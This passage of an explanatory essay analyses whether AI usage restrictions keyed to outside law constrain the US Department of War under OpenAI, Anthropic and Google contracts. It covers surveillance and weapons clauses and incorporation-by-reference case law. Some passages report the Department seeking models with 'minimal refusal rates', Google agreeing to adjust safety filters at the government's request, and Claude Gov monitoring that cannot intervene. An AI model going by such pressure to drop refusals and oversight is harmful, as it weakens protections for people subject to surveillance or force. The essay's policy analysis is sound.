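# Whether AI usage restrictions tied to outside law limit how AI is deployed

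## How AI vendors restrict use, and what it means to tie a restriction to law

Companies that sell large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish usage policies, the part of their terms that states what customers may not do with the models. Some large customers negotiate these policies. Some limits prohibit a specific use outright, while others prohibit a use only where a law, a regulation or the customer's own policy already does. This difference was central to a public dispute in early 2026. The US Department of Defense (the Department), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, wanted AI companies to allow every lawful use. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepted, in a contract whose limits rely on existing law. Whether such limits keep a customer from doing anything it could otherwise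 do depends equally on their wording and on who controls the law they cite.

### From a web page to a contract term

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) contain a short list of things for which customers "cannot use our services", including harassment, terrorism and "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". Such a list binds customers through incorporation by reference, which means that a contract makes an outside document part of its terms by naming it, without reprinting it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate its usage policy this way and allow customers to use the service only in compliance with the terms. They also require each party to comply with all laws that apply to it. So an ordinary commercial contract already contains both the vendor's own list and a general promise to obey the law. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably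 believes has broken either.

Anthropic can also update these terms without the customer's signature by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days, or immediately if the update responds to a change in the law. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal buyers instead attaches to each order the usage policy in force on the order's start date. A later change does not apply to a running order unless the agency buys more services in the meantime or a change in the law requires it.

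A vendor can also write a looser list for a particular customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", and the Department's suppliers had such a version. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described it in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought against the government. As of January 2026, the policy for Department work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

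For ordinary commercial customers, Anthropic has three layers of protection: the usage policy, training that shapes the model's behavior, and safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accordingly described the usage policy for Department work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Department used the model, so the policy's wording matters a great deal in this kind of deployment.

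### Three forms of restriction

Suppose a vendor worries that a customer will use its model to follow people's movements on a large scale. It could write a free-standing restriction, a contract term that forbids a named use whether or not the law allows it:

> The customer shall not use the model to track the movements of people in the United States in bulk.

Checking whether the customer has broken this term means comparing what the customer did with the term's wording. People will argue about what "track" and "in bulk" mean, but they don't need to consult a statute to apply the term.

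The vendor could instead write a law-keyed clause, which forbids a use only where an outside law, regulation or policy forbids it:

> The customer shall not use the model to track the movements of people in the United States in bulk where applicable law or the customer's own policy prohibits such tracking.

The last dozen words of this clause make its ban depend on other documents. If those documents permit the tracking, so does the clause. A quick reader will take it for the same ban because it names the same activity and uses the same "shall not".

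Or the vendor could grant a broad permission, limited only by law:

> The customer may use the model for any lawful purpose.

This is an "any lawful use" clause; some contracts have "all lawful purposes" instead. It names no activity at all.

A real example shows how the three differ. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that a capable model could automatically assemble such scattered records into a picture of any person's life, and do so for very many people. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI. If he is right about the law, an agency that feeds purchased location records into the model breaches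 the free-standing restriction but not the "any lawful use" clause. It does not breach the law-keyed clause either, unless the agency's own policy forbids the practice. So although the law-keyed clause reads like the free-standing restriction, in this case it permits the same use as the "any lawful use" clause.

A clause's added constraint is the set of uses it forbids that law and customer policy do not already forbid. If A is the activity the clause names and R is everything that law and customer policy forbid, then a free-standing restriction forbids all of A, and its added constraint is the part of A outside R. A law-keyed clause forbids only the part of A inside R, so its added constraint is empty.

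The result holds by construction, but only while R means the same thing in the contract as it does outside it. If the contract refers to the law as it stood on a stated date, and the law later loosens, the clause still forbids what the law now allows. A clause that adds no constraint can still have value, as Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. Restating a legal duty in a contract may leave the duty unchanged but change the remedies, because the vendor can then treat unlawful use as a breach of contract.

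Contracts usually combine these forms of restriction. OpenAI's list bans weapons use outright, but it also bans "illicit activities, goods, or services", which is hard to apply without checking what the law prohibits. OpenAI's agreement with the Department combines a broad permission with clauses that cite particular laws and policies.

There is a serious argument for tying restrictions to law. According to Tillipman, the government objects to Anthropic's terms because a restriction that is not tied to law lets a private company decide which lawful uses are off limits. Amodei did not dispute that the Department, and not private companies, makes military decisions. He made the narrower claim that some uses undermine democratic values or exceed what present models can do reliably, and that a vendor may decline to supply its product for those. The two positions differ only over lawful uses that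 the vendor thinks the law should not allow or its model cannot safely perform, and a clause tied to law adds no restriction on those uses.

### Why it matters who the customer is

Suppose a hospital buys a model under a clause forbidding any use of patient records that privacy law forbids. The clause may add little to the hospital's existing duties, but the hospital cannot narrow it, because the legislature writes the law and a regulator enforces it. The hospital can lobby for an amendment but cannot make one itself. If the clause also forbids uses that violate "the customer's own policy", the hospital can change that part of the restriction whenever it likes by rewriting its policy.

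Like a hospital, a government department cannot change some of the rules that bind it, but like a legislature, it can change others. The Department cannot repeal a statute or amend the Constitution, but it issues its own directives, including Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A contract that forbids a use of AI in weapons where "Department policy" forbids it therefore ties the customer to a rule that the customer wrote and can revise.

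The Department has shown some willingness to revise such rules. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. It also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, and it would be wrong to read it as a plan to relax that directive. But the board's authority matters for a usage restriction tied to law, because it lets the Department waive its own requirements but not statutory ones.

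Even when the text of a law stays fixed, someone has to decide what it permits. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that under an "any lawful use" term, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A vendor that reads the law differently can start a dispute, but it may not be resolved until months or years after the use in question. The Fourth Amendment (the constitutional limit on searches) and the surveillance statutes bind the government with or without a contract, as the paper also notes, so the government's initial reading need not be final.

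### How the US government buys AI

Whether a vendor's usage policy applies to a government customer depends partly on how the government buys. Tillipman's survey in Washington Technology describes several purchasing routes, which differ in whose contract text the parties start from.

Agencies most commonly buy AI through an ordinary commercial purchase under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for contracts. They buy existing products on customary market terms, so the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, apply by default. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want more money. Similarly, when an agency adds an AI feature such as Microsoft Copilot to software it already licenses, the existing licence governs the feature, and renegotiating the AI terms would mean renegotiating the whole deal.

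Agencies can also order from the Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The GSA negotiates a master agreement, and agencies that order under it inherit its terms, with little authority to change them. These agreements keep much of the vendor's own text. OpenAI's services agreement for federal buyers, which carries a GSA approval mark of 30 April 2026, forbids use that violates either applicable law or OpenAI's policies. It gives agencies only the rights that all other customers have, except where the law prohibits such a limit. Anthropic's version for federal buyers requires an agency that wants more rights to negotiate a written addendum. The Schedule may become less favorable to vendors. According to Tillipman, the GSA had proposed by March 2026 to extend the "any lawful" standard to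 civilian purchases, with a draft clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies.

Negotiated procurement, under Part 15 of the same regulation, gives an agency more freedom than the regulation's other methods to shape its own terms on usage rights, transparency and governance. But it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

The regulation does not cover other transaction agreements, which agencies use for research, prototypes and some production work. The two sides negotiate the terms, so the government can secure broad rights and a vendor can add restrictions. Because there are no default terms, a usage policy applies only if the vendor gets it written into the agreement.

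Sometimes the AI developer has no contract with the end user for a particular deployment. Instead, the government contract is held by an integrator, a firm that builds other companies' technology into its own product. By March 2026, Claude was running on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a product of the data-analysis contractor Palantir. Tillipman observed that in such arrangements the limits on use may sit in a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer, with its own rights and remedies. The developer's direct agreement with the government, if it has one, may then cover little of how the model is used in the field. The looser usage policy described above fits this pattern, since the Department's platform partners had agreed to it.

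The agreements at the centre of the 2026 dispute took the contracting route that has no default usage terms. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's 2025 award was a prototype other transaction agreement, and Tillipman describes Anthropic's award in the same way. OpenAI did not name the type of contract when it announced its new deal in February 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* has since reported on records obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, which include an amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February 2026 among the paperwork for the 2025 prototype deals and their later amendments. This suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's new terms came from amending its existing other transaction agreement. If so, no regulation supplied OpenAI's usage policy as a starting point, and OpenAI had to ask for every limit in the text and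 get the Department to accept it.

### The dates

On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to every Department contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree, and on the 26th Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, the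 day the government moved to cut Anthropic off, OpenAI reached its agreement to deploy models on the Department's classified networks. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) and announced additional language on domestic surveillance on 2 March.

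## What the published clauses forbid

OpenAI has published two paragraphs of its agreement with the Department, plus two sentences added on 2 March. It presents them alongside three "red lines". No customer may use its technology to conduct mass surveillance within the United States, to control autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions, as a "social credit" system would. Each red line rules out a use regardless of the law. The contract covers the same subjects in different wording, so readers have to read it separately from the red lines to find out what the Department agreed to.

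### The text of 27 February

Under the first sentence, the Department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", provided the use is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, written for the AI lab Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) found that this qualification adds little. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful". Operational requirements are whatever the Department's operations require, so they can hardly limit those operations. The protocols are vaguer, and Howard and Versweyveld think that no well-established ones exist yet for such systems and that the military could set its own. Even if the AI industry's existing testing practices qualify, as a vendor might argue, the sentence doesn't specify any, so OpenAI would have trouble showing that the Department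 had agreed to a particular one.

The next sentence prohibits using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no rule requires human control, the general permission applies. The main US rule on the subject is the Department's own Directive 3000.09. The word "independently" narrows the prohibition further, since a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not directing a weapon independently. OpenAI's red line on weapons contains neither limitation.

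The same sentence also covers "other high-stakes decisions", but only those "that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". The authorities are presumably the law, regulation and Department policy just named. Suppose a model scores visitors to a military base and decides on its own whom the guards search. Many people would call that a high-stakes automated decision, but the clause covers it only if an existing rule requires a person to approve the search. The clause also forbids the system only to "assume" such decisions, and an official who approves a model's recommendations without reading them has arguably still made the decision, at least formally.

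Only one sentence carries a date. It cites "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" and provides that AI in autonomous or partly autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld take this as a plain description of the directive, which creates no duty under the contract because nothing in the sentence makes the directive part of the contract. That seems a little quick. "Must" is the ordinary language of obligation, and parties seldom put a sentence in a contract merely for information. But even as a full obligation, the sentence requires tests and forbids no weapon: a fully autonomous system that passes its tests satisfies it. (Whether the date fixes the directive's 2023 text is a separate question.)

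The second paragraph, on surveillance, requires the Department to handle private information in intelligence work in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 (the president's standing order on intelligence work), and Department directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Department already had to comply with all of these. The next sentence prohibits using the model for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" and ends with the words "as consistent with these authorities". This is the nearest thing in the original text to a ban on mass surveillance.

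Almost every part of that sentence leaves room for some monitoring. Monitoring that follows an internal procedure is arguably not "unconstrained". The term "private information" would have left location histories, browsing records and financial data bought from brokers "up for grabs", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it. The closing phrase is awkward, but it most naturally means that the ban extends only as far as the listed laws do.

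The last sentence of the paragraph bars "domestic law-enforcement activities" except where the Posse Comitatus Act "and other applicable law" permit them. The Act, passed in 1878, limits the use of the military to enforce civilian law. This restriction, like the others in the text of 27 February, therefore comes from law or Department policy. The one possible exception is the sentence on testing, which may impose a duty of its own.

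### Two readings of that text

Howard and Versweyveld quote three lawyers who read the text as permitting whatever is lawful. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, thought the Department could use the system "for all lawful purposes. The end." The only other real restriction he found was Department policy, which the Department can change whenever it wants. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department attorney, was still working out the terms but increasingly thought they "were not substantive restrictions on what DoD could do". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who had called everything after the "all lawful use" part inoperative "except as window dressing".

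Officials described the deal similarly, but more approvingly. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026), a State Department official wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use" of OpenAI's systems. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a senior foreign-assistance official, as saying that the Department "references certain existing legal authorities" in its contracts and includes some agreed safety mechanisms. Lewin added that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected.

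OpenAI maintains that its red lines hold and is "confident" that the Department cannot use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to power autonomous weapons. Besides the contract, it relies on the technical controls it runs on the model, its own staff working alongside the Department, and existing law. For weapons, it also relies on the models running only in the cloud. Bullock, Rozenshtein and Carson were discussing the contract text, so a reader who trusts the technical controls can accept their reading and still believe OpenAI about the outcome.

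OpenAI's one argument about the text itself is that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and the contract makes explicit that it is not a lawful use. If everything people mean by mass surveillance were already illegal, a clause tied to law would be enough to forbid it. Laperruque (2026) doubts that premise in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*. The Department had just rejected Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance because it wanted every lawful use, which implies that it considers some such surveillance lawful. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the Department also objected on principle to a vendor setting limits, and might have rejected the ban even if it considered all such surveillance illegal.

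OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about the contract. In September 2026 its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the three restrictions "are also reflected in our signed agreement", and he listed them in their free-standing form. The published sentence on weapons forbids less than the red line does, so it does not support his claim. Either an unpublished clause goes further, or "reflected" means only that the agreement addresses each subject.

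### The amendment of 2 March

The criticism was mainly about surveillance, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. When Axios reported the new wording, the two sides had agreed on it but not yet formally signed it.

The first sentence of the new clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", lists the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA as examples, and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. This ban is broader than the old one because it drops the words "unconstrained" and "private information", also applies outside intelligence activities, and covers surveillance of a single person, since it does not mention "mass" surveillance. However, the added word "intentionally" makes it narrower.

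Tillipman points out that the opening phrase could either condition the ban or simply reinforce it. If it conditions the ban, the Department has promised only not to conduct surveillance that the listed laws already forbid. If it reinforces the ban, the sentence means roughly that the Department will not use the system for domestic surveillance, and that this is in keeping with the law. Tillipman leans towards the first reading because the rest of the agreement defines its limits by reference to authorities that the government interprets.

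Another argument for that reading is that an outright ban would forbid the Department to use the model even for lawful, court-approved surveillance. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, gives the example of a wiretap on Americans suspected of spying for Russia. It would be odd for the Department to give up such uses days after insisting on all lawful ones. But it may not have given up much, since the FBI, which does most of that work inside the United States, is not part of the Department.

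The second sentence begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and records the Department's understanding that the limitation prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". In form, this explains the first sentence and does not add a further ban. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, collects early legal reactions to it. A lawyer Howard consulted thought the statement might help OpenAI in court, because a contract requires a "meeting of the minds", but that it did not change the dependence on applicable laws. Bullock called the amendment "a significant improvement over the previous language with respect to surveillance" but noted that it does not address autonomous weapons. The critics' verdict on the original text therefore still stands for weapons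 and high-stakes decisions, but two of them came to view the surveillance terms more favorably (Carson's view is below).

### A test for added constraint

Laws and policies change, so the set R used above should be written as U(t), the uses that law and customer policy forbid at time t. Let B be the uses that the contract's clauses forbid. The added constraint is then B minus U(t), the uses that the clauses forbid but law and customer policy do not forbid at time t.

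A law-keyed clause with a moving reference refers to the law as it stands when the use takes place. If such a clause is a contract's only limit, B always lies inside U(t), so the added constraint stays empty however strict or loose the law becomes. If the Department deletes a rule from one of its policies, both U(t) and B shrink. When a contract has several clauses, B contains everything that any of them forbids, so a single free-standing ban is enough to give the whole contract an added constraint.

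The table applies the test to five sample uses of OpenAI's model, on the law and policy in force in March 2026.

| Sample use | Already in U(t)? | Forbidden by the text of 27 February? | Forbidden after 2 March? | Added constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing Americans' phone calls that the Department intercepted without a legally required court order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Directing a weapon where neither law nor Department policy requires human control | No | No | No | No |
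| Making a high-stakes decision that no rule reserves for a human | No | No | No | No |
| Following named Americans for weeks through purchased location records | No | No | Yes, if the ban stands on its own | Yes, on that reading |
| Translating foreign messages for the NSA | No | No | Yes, if the exclusion OpenAI describes is in the contract | Yes, on that condition |

OpenAI's red lines rule out the second and third uses, but the published clauses do not. Whether the last two are forbidden depends on how one reads the amendment and on a term that OpenAI has described but not quoted.

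### Purchased data about Americans

Amodei worried about the bulk analysis of purchased records about Americans. Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2026) that this is "not currently restricted by law or prohibited by law". No independent court has ruled on such purchases, but if Jain is right, the practice lies outside U(t), and a clause that actually forbids it adds a constraint.

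In the reaction that thezvi reprints, Carson wrote that a prohibition on using commercial datasets for intelligence "goes beyond current (bad) law", and that the amendment's language seemed an improvement if the parties carried it out in good faith. He then looked for ways around the clause by playing an "evil" general counsel for the Department. This imaginary lawyer argues that "surveillance" is a technical term in FISA for intercepting communications, and that because the amendment cites FISA, analyzing lawfully purchased records is not surveillance. He also argues that "tracking" implies following a particular target over time and that "monitoring" implies persistence too, so a single search for everyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March would be none of the three. The lawyer also finds the phrase "the Department understands" useful, since the parties could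 have written "this limitation prohibits" instead.

The first step is the weakest, because FISA defines "electronic surveillance", not surveillance in general, and the amendment itself treats the use of purchased data as one way of tracking, surveilling or monitoring someone. If purchased data could never count, those words would have no effect. The argument about persistence is stronger, at least for one-off searches. Laperruque adds that the government has long taken "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The word "use" in the amendment weighs against applying that view to this contract. But the laws the contract cites do not generally define "tracking" or "monitoring", and Laperruque can imagine a distinction under which working out where a person has been is tracking, but computing a social score from the same data is not.

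If "consistent with applicable laws" limits the whole amendment to unlawful surveillance, the mention of purchased data is also nearly pointless, because buying and using that data is mostly lawful. OpenAI asked for the sentence after critics complained about this lawful practice, and Axios reported that Altman told the public he wanted the point "especially clear, including around commercially acquired information". A judge who knew this history would have good reason to treat the sentence as a real ban.

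The Department's behavior is a reason to hesitate. By thezvi's account, which draws partly on private sources, the Department had insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Bullock was "confused" that it would accept from OpenAI something so close to what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. The Department may have cared less about this kind of analysis than about Anthropic, or it may not think it gave anything up. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", which fits either explanation.

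The amendment probably adds a constraint, though a smaller one than a quick reading suggests. It most clearly covers the deliberate, sustained tracking of identifiable Americans through purchased records. It is doubtful whether it also covers one-off searches, or Americans' data that turns up in a search aimed at someone else.

### The exclusion of the intelligence agencies

The other candidate restricts who may use the system rather than what they may use it for. According to OpenAI, the Department affirmed that "Department of War intelligence agencies like the NSA" will not use its services, and that serving them would require a new agreement. No law stops the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department's signals intelligence agency, from using a commercial language model. If the exclusion is a term of the contract, it therefore rules out every lawful use the NSA might make of the system,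 including translation and summaries. Applying the exclusion doesn't require deciding what "surveillance" means, and the Department cannot lift it by rewriting a directive.

That makes it a stronger restriction than the one on purchased data, but there is less evidence for it. OpenAI quotes the two sentences on surveillance but reports the exclusion without quoting any text. An affirmation might be a clause, a side letter or an assurance given in a meeting, and these would bind the Department to very different degrees. OpenAI's announcement says that undoing the exclusion would require "a new agreement", while Altman, as Axios reported, spoke of "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. Either should need OpenAI's consent, but a modification is quicker and easier to miss.

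Laperruque calls the exclusion meaningful, given the NSA's history of dragnet surveillance, but asks how it would work in practice. A joint task force may include intelligence personnel alongside soldiers who have access to the system. An excluded agency could also ask another part of the Department to run a task on its behalf. Both arrangements comply if the exclusion restricts only who logs in, but if it also covers work done for the agencies' benefit, someone has to check where each task came from. Laperruque also asks whether OpenAI regards the exclusion as temporary.

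A term in one contract also does not govern another. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that when OpenAI announced the exclusion, it had a separate, active $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to the Department's cyberwarfare command. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. But it shows that a customer can be closely tied to the NSA and still fall outside the exclusion as OpenAI worded it.

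### Google's classified agreement

Google signed its own deal for classified work on 27 April 2026. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended an existing contract with the Department (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google has not published the text, so the known wording comes from a report in The Information, a technology news site, which other outlets repeated.

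As in OpenAI's case, the permission is broad, covering "any lawful government purpose". The sentence quoted in The Jerusalem Post concerns mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control". It describes the system as one that "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes. On paper, these limits cover more than OpenAI's sentence on weapons, because they mention target selection and apply whether or not any law or policy requires human control.

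Google's clause is weak because of its verb. Bullock, quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, thinks the phrase carries no legal weight, so such use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. On that reading, B in the test is empty and there is nothing to compare with U(t). Google's clause names the uses outright but only recommends against them. OpenAI's clause on weapons also adds no constraint, even though its verb is firm ("will not be used"), because what it prohibits depends on law. A lawyer for Google could answer that the parties expressly "agree" to the sentence and that a court should give it some effect. Even then, the Department would keep a good deal of freedom, because the sentence covers only uses without "appropriate" oversight. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that such oversight need not put a person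 between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Grammatically, the condition may even apply to mass surveillance, which would then be acceptable with appropriate oversight.

The agreement also gives Google no "right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized his employer's deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google said it remains committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, but this statement describes no duty on the Department's part.

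### The contract records

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract files through its lawsuit, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, but the government had blacked out much of the text. It redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI amendment of 27 February. That section could contain a restriction stronger than any OpenAI has published, or only a schedule of meetings. The Google and xAI records have no such section, but this is weak evidence about those companies' terms, because the government had not yet produced their contracts for classified networks when The Intercept published its findings.

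The readable parts of the agreements describe the companies' work more than the limits on it. All four 2025 agreements, including Anthropic's, provide for refining models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Autonomy was therefore part of the work from the start. This is compatible with a ban on autonomous weapons, since an autonomous system may be a supply truck.

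The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the OpenAI contract, numbered P00003, that would have required the company to deliver "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was the Department's draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Department also denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003 that day. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading about Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is redacted. Since both parties deny that the phrase is in the contract, it is unsafe to count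 it as a term. The draft does show that the Department wanted few refusals from the model as well as few restrictions in the contract, and that a section on deliverables can affect how the system behaves as much as a section on permitted uses.

Congress has seen no more of the Department's AI agreements than the public has. On 1 May 2026, the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. In a letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Department had disclosed only that the agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full terms, any differences between the companies, and the safeguards on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also asked whether OpenAI's language on 1 May was the same as on 28 February, so even a senator could not tell whether the published clauses were still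 in force.

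## Which version of the law the contract refers to

A restriction that depends on law or policy can weaken if the law or policy changes, even if the contract stays the same. OpenAI says in its announcement that its agreement prevents this by referring to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". According to the company, the Department must therefore keep to today's standards when it uses OpenAI's systems, even if the rules later change.

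If OpenAI is right, the contract will forbid more than the law does once the Department or Congress relaxes one of those rules. This can happen only if the contract makes the cited rules part of its terms and fixes them as they stood when the parties signed.

Drafters often signal a moving reference, which follows a law as it changes, with the words "as amended from time to time". A fixed-date reference is a reference to a law as it stood on a stated date, whatever happens to it later. As the test for added constraint showed, a law-keyed clause with a moving reference never forbids more than law and policy do at the time. A fixed-date reference can. If s is the date of signing and A is the activity that the clause names, the clause forbids A ∩ U(s), so its added constraint at time t is

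(A ∩ U(s)) \ U(t).

A fixed-date reference adds restrictions only on the uses within A that law or policy forbade at signing but no longer forbids. No such uses exist on the day of signing, and they appear only if the rules loosen, so the reference protects against deregulation. If the rules tighten, the clause adds nothing, but the customer has to obey the new rules anyway.

### When a cited rule becomes a term

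US courts do not assume that a contract contains every rule it mentions. The test for federal contracts comes from *Northrop Grumman Info. Tech., Inc. v. United States* (2008), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most contract claims against the US government. Northrop Grumman's predecessor had leased the Army a program for sending data to many computers at once. Before the deal, an Army employee signed a letter, drafted by the company, that described the software as "essential" to the Army's systems. The software did not work well with those systems, and the Army declined to renew the lease. The company sued for $570,000, arguing that the letter was a warranty and that the lease had incorporated it by mentioning that the government had provided "required information" about the software's "essential use".

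The court disagreed, holding that a contract must identify the outside document explicitly, or at least precisely, and must also make clear that the reference is meant to bring the document into the contract. Acknowledging that a document is relevant, for instance as "background law", is not enough. The lease did neither. "Required information" could have meant any number of letters and conversations, and the lease only stated that the government had supplied it. The court did not require "magic words", but it recommended familiar ones, such as "is hereby incorporated by reference", along with identifying details such as the document's title and date.

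The Federal Circuit's *St. Christopher Associates, L.P. v. U.S.* (2008), decided a few months earlier, shows that a government body can ignore its own rules without breaching a contract on the same subject if the contract does not incorporate them. In 1997, the owner of an apartment building for elderly people in Hartford, Connecticut, asked the federal housing department to approve a rent increase and got no reply. The court agreed that a federal regulation and the department's own handbook required the department to consider such requests. But the owner conceded that its agreement with the department incorporated neither, and the court refused to imply the duty into the agreement, so the claim for breach of contract failed.

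Small differences in wording have decided other cases. In Northrop Grumman's case, the Federal Circuit discussed an earlier agreement that was "subject to" the present and future regulations of the Farmers Home Administration. That wording had not been enough to incorporate them all. The court contrasted it with contracts that did incorporate certain regulations, by attaching their text as an exhibit and giving them the same force as if the parties had written them out in full.

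The Federal Circuit still applies the test strictly. In *Beacon Point Associates LLC v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2025), a company had leased surgical equipment to a veterans' hospital in Atlanta. Its price quote required the agency to renew the lease if it had the money, and the company told the agency by email that the quote "needs to be part of the contract". The contract the company then signed cited the quote by number and date but left the space for the accepted items blank. When the agency did not renew, the company claimed about $637,000 and lost. The court would not consider the emails, because the language of the contract itself has to show that another document is incorporated. It distinguished a 2022 case in which the contract was clear enough because it provided that a company's terms "will apply to all operations".

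The Federal Circuit drew its test from general contract law, citing other federal courts and most states. A court would therefore probably apply much the same test to OpenAI's agreement, even if it is an other transaction agreement.

The published text clearly identifies Directive 3000.09 by number and date. Whether the parties meant to bring the directive into the contract is less clear, since the sentence begins only with "Per" and has no words of incorporation. Howard and Versweyveld's view that the sentence merely describes the directive fits the court's category of background law. The date, "(dtd 25 January 2023)", may show only which directive the parties had in mind, because the court lists a date among the details that identify a document. It therefore helps OpenAI less than it might seem to.

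OpenAI has a better argument, which does not depend on incorporating the directive. If the word "must" creates a duty to test, that duty is a term because the parties wrote it into their agreement. The rest of the directive, including its rule on human judgment over the use of force, would not be part of the agreement.

A court might still treat the sentence as background. Holland & Knight's *Simple Incorporation By Reference Is Insufficient To Make Subcontract’s Scope of Work* (2011) describes a subcontract that mentioned an earlier agreement only in its "whereas" section. The court held that such introductory clauses "are not considered contractual" and could not override the subcontract's express terms. But OpenAI's sentence is harder to dismiss because it is not in an introduction and follows two sentences that plainly allocate rights and duties.

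The wording is stronger in the surveillance paragraph, under which the handling of private information in intelligence work "will comply with" the listed laws. That is closer to "will apply to all operations" than to "Per". The Department has probably promised to comply, and if so, violating one of those laws would also breach the contract. It is still unclear which version of the laws the Department promised to follow.

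### Three disputes over later law

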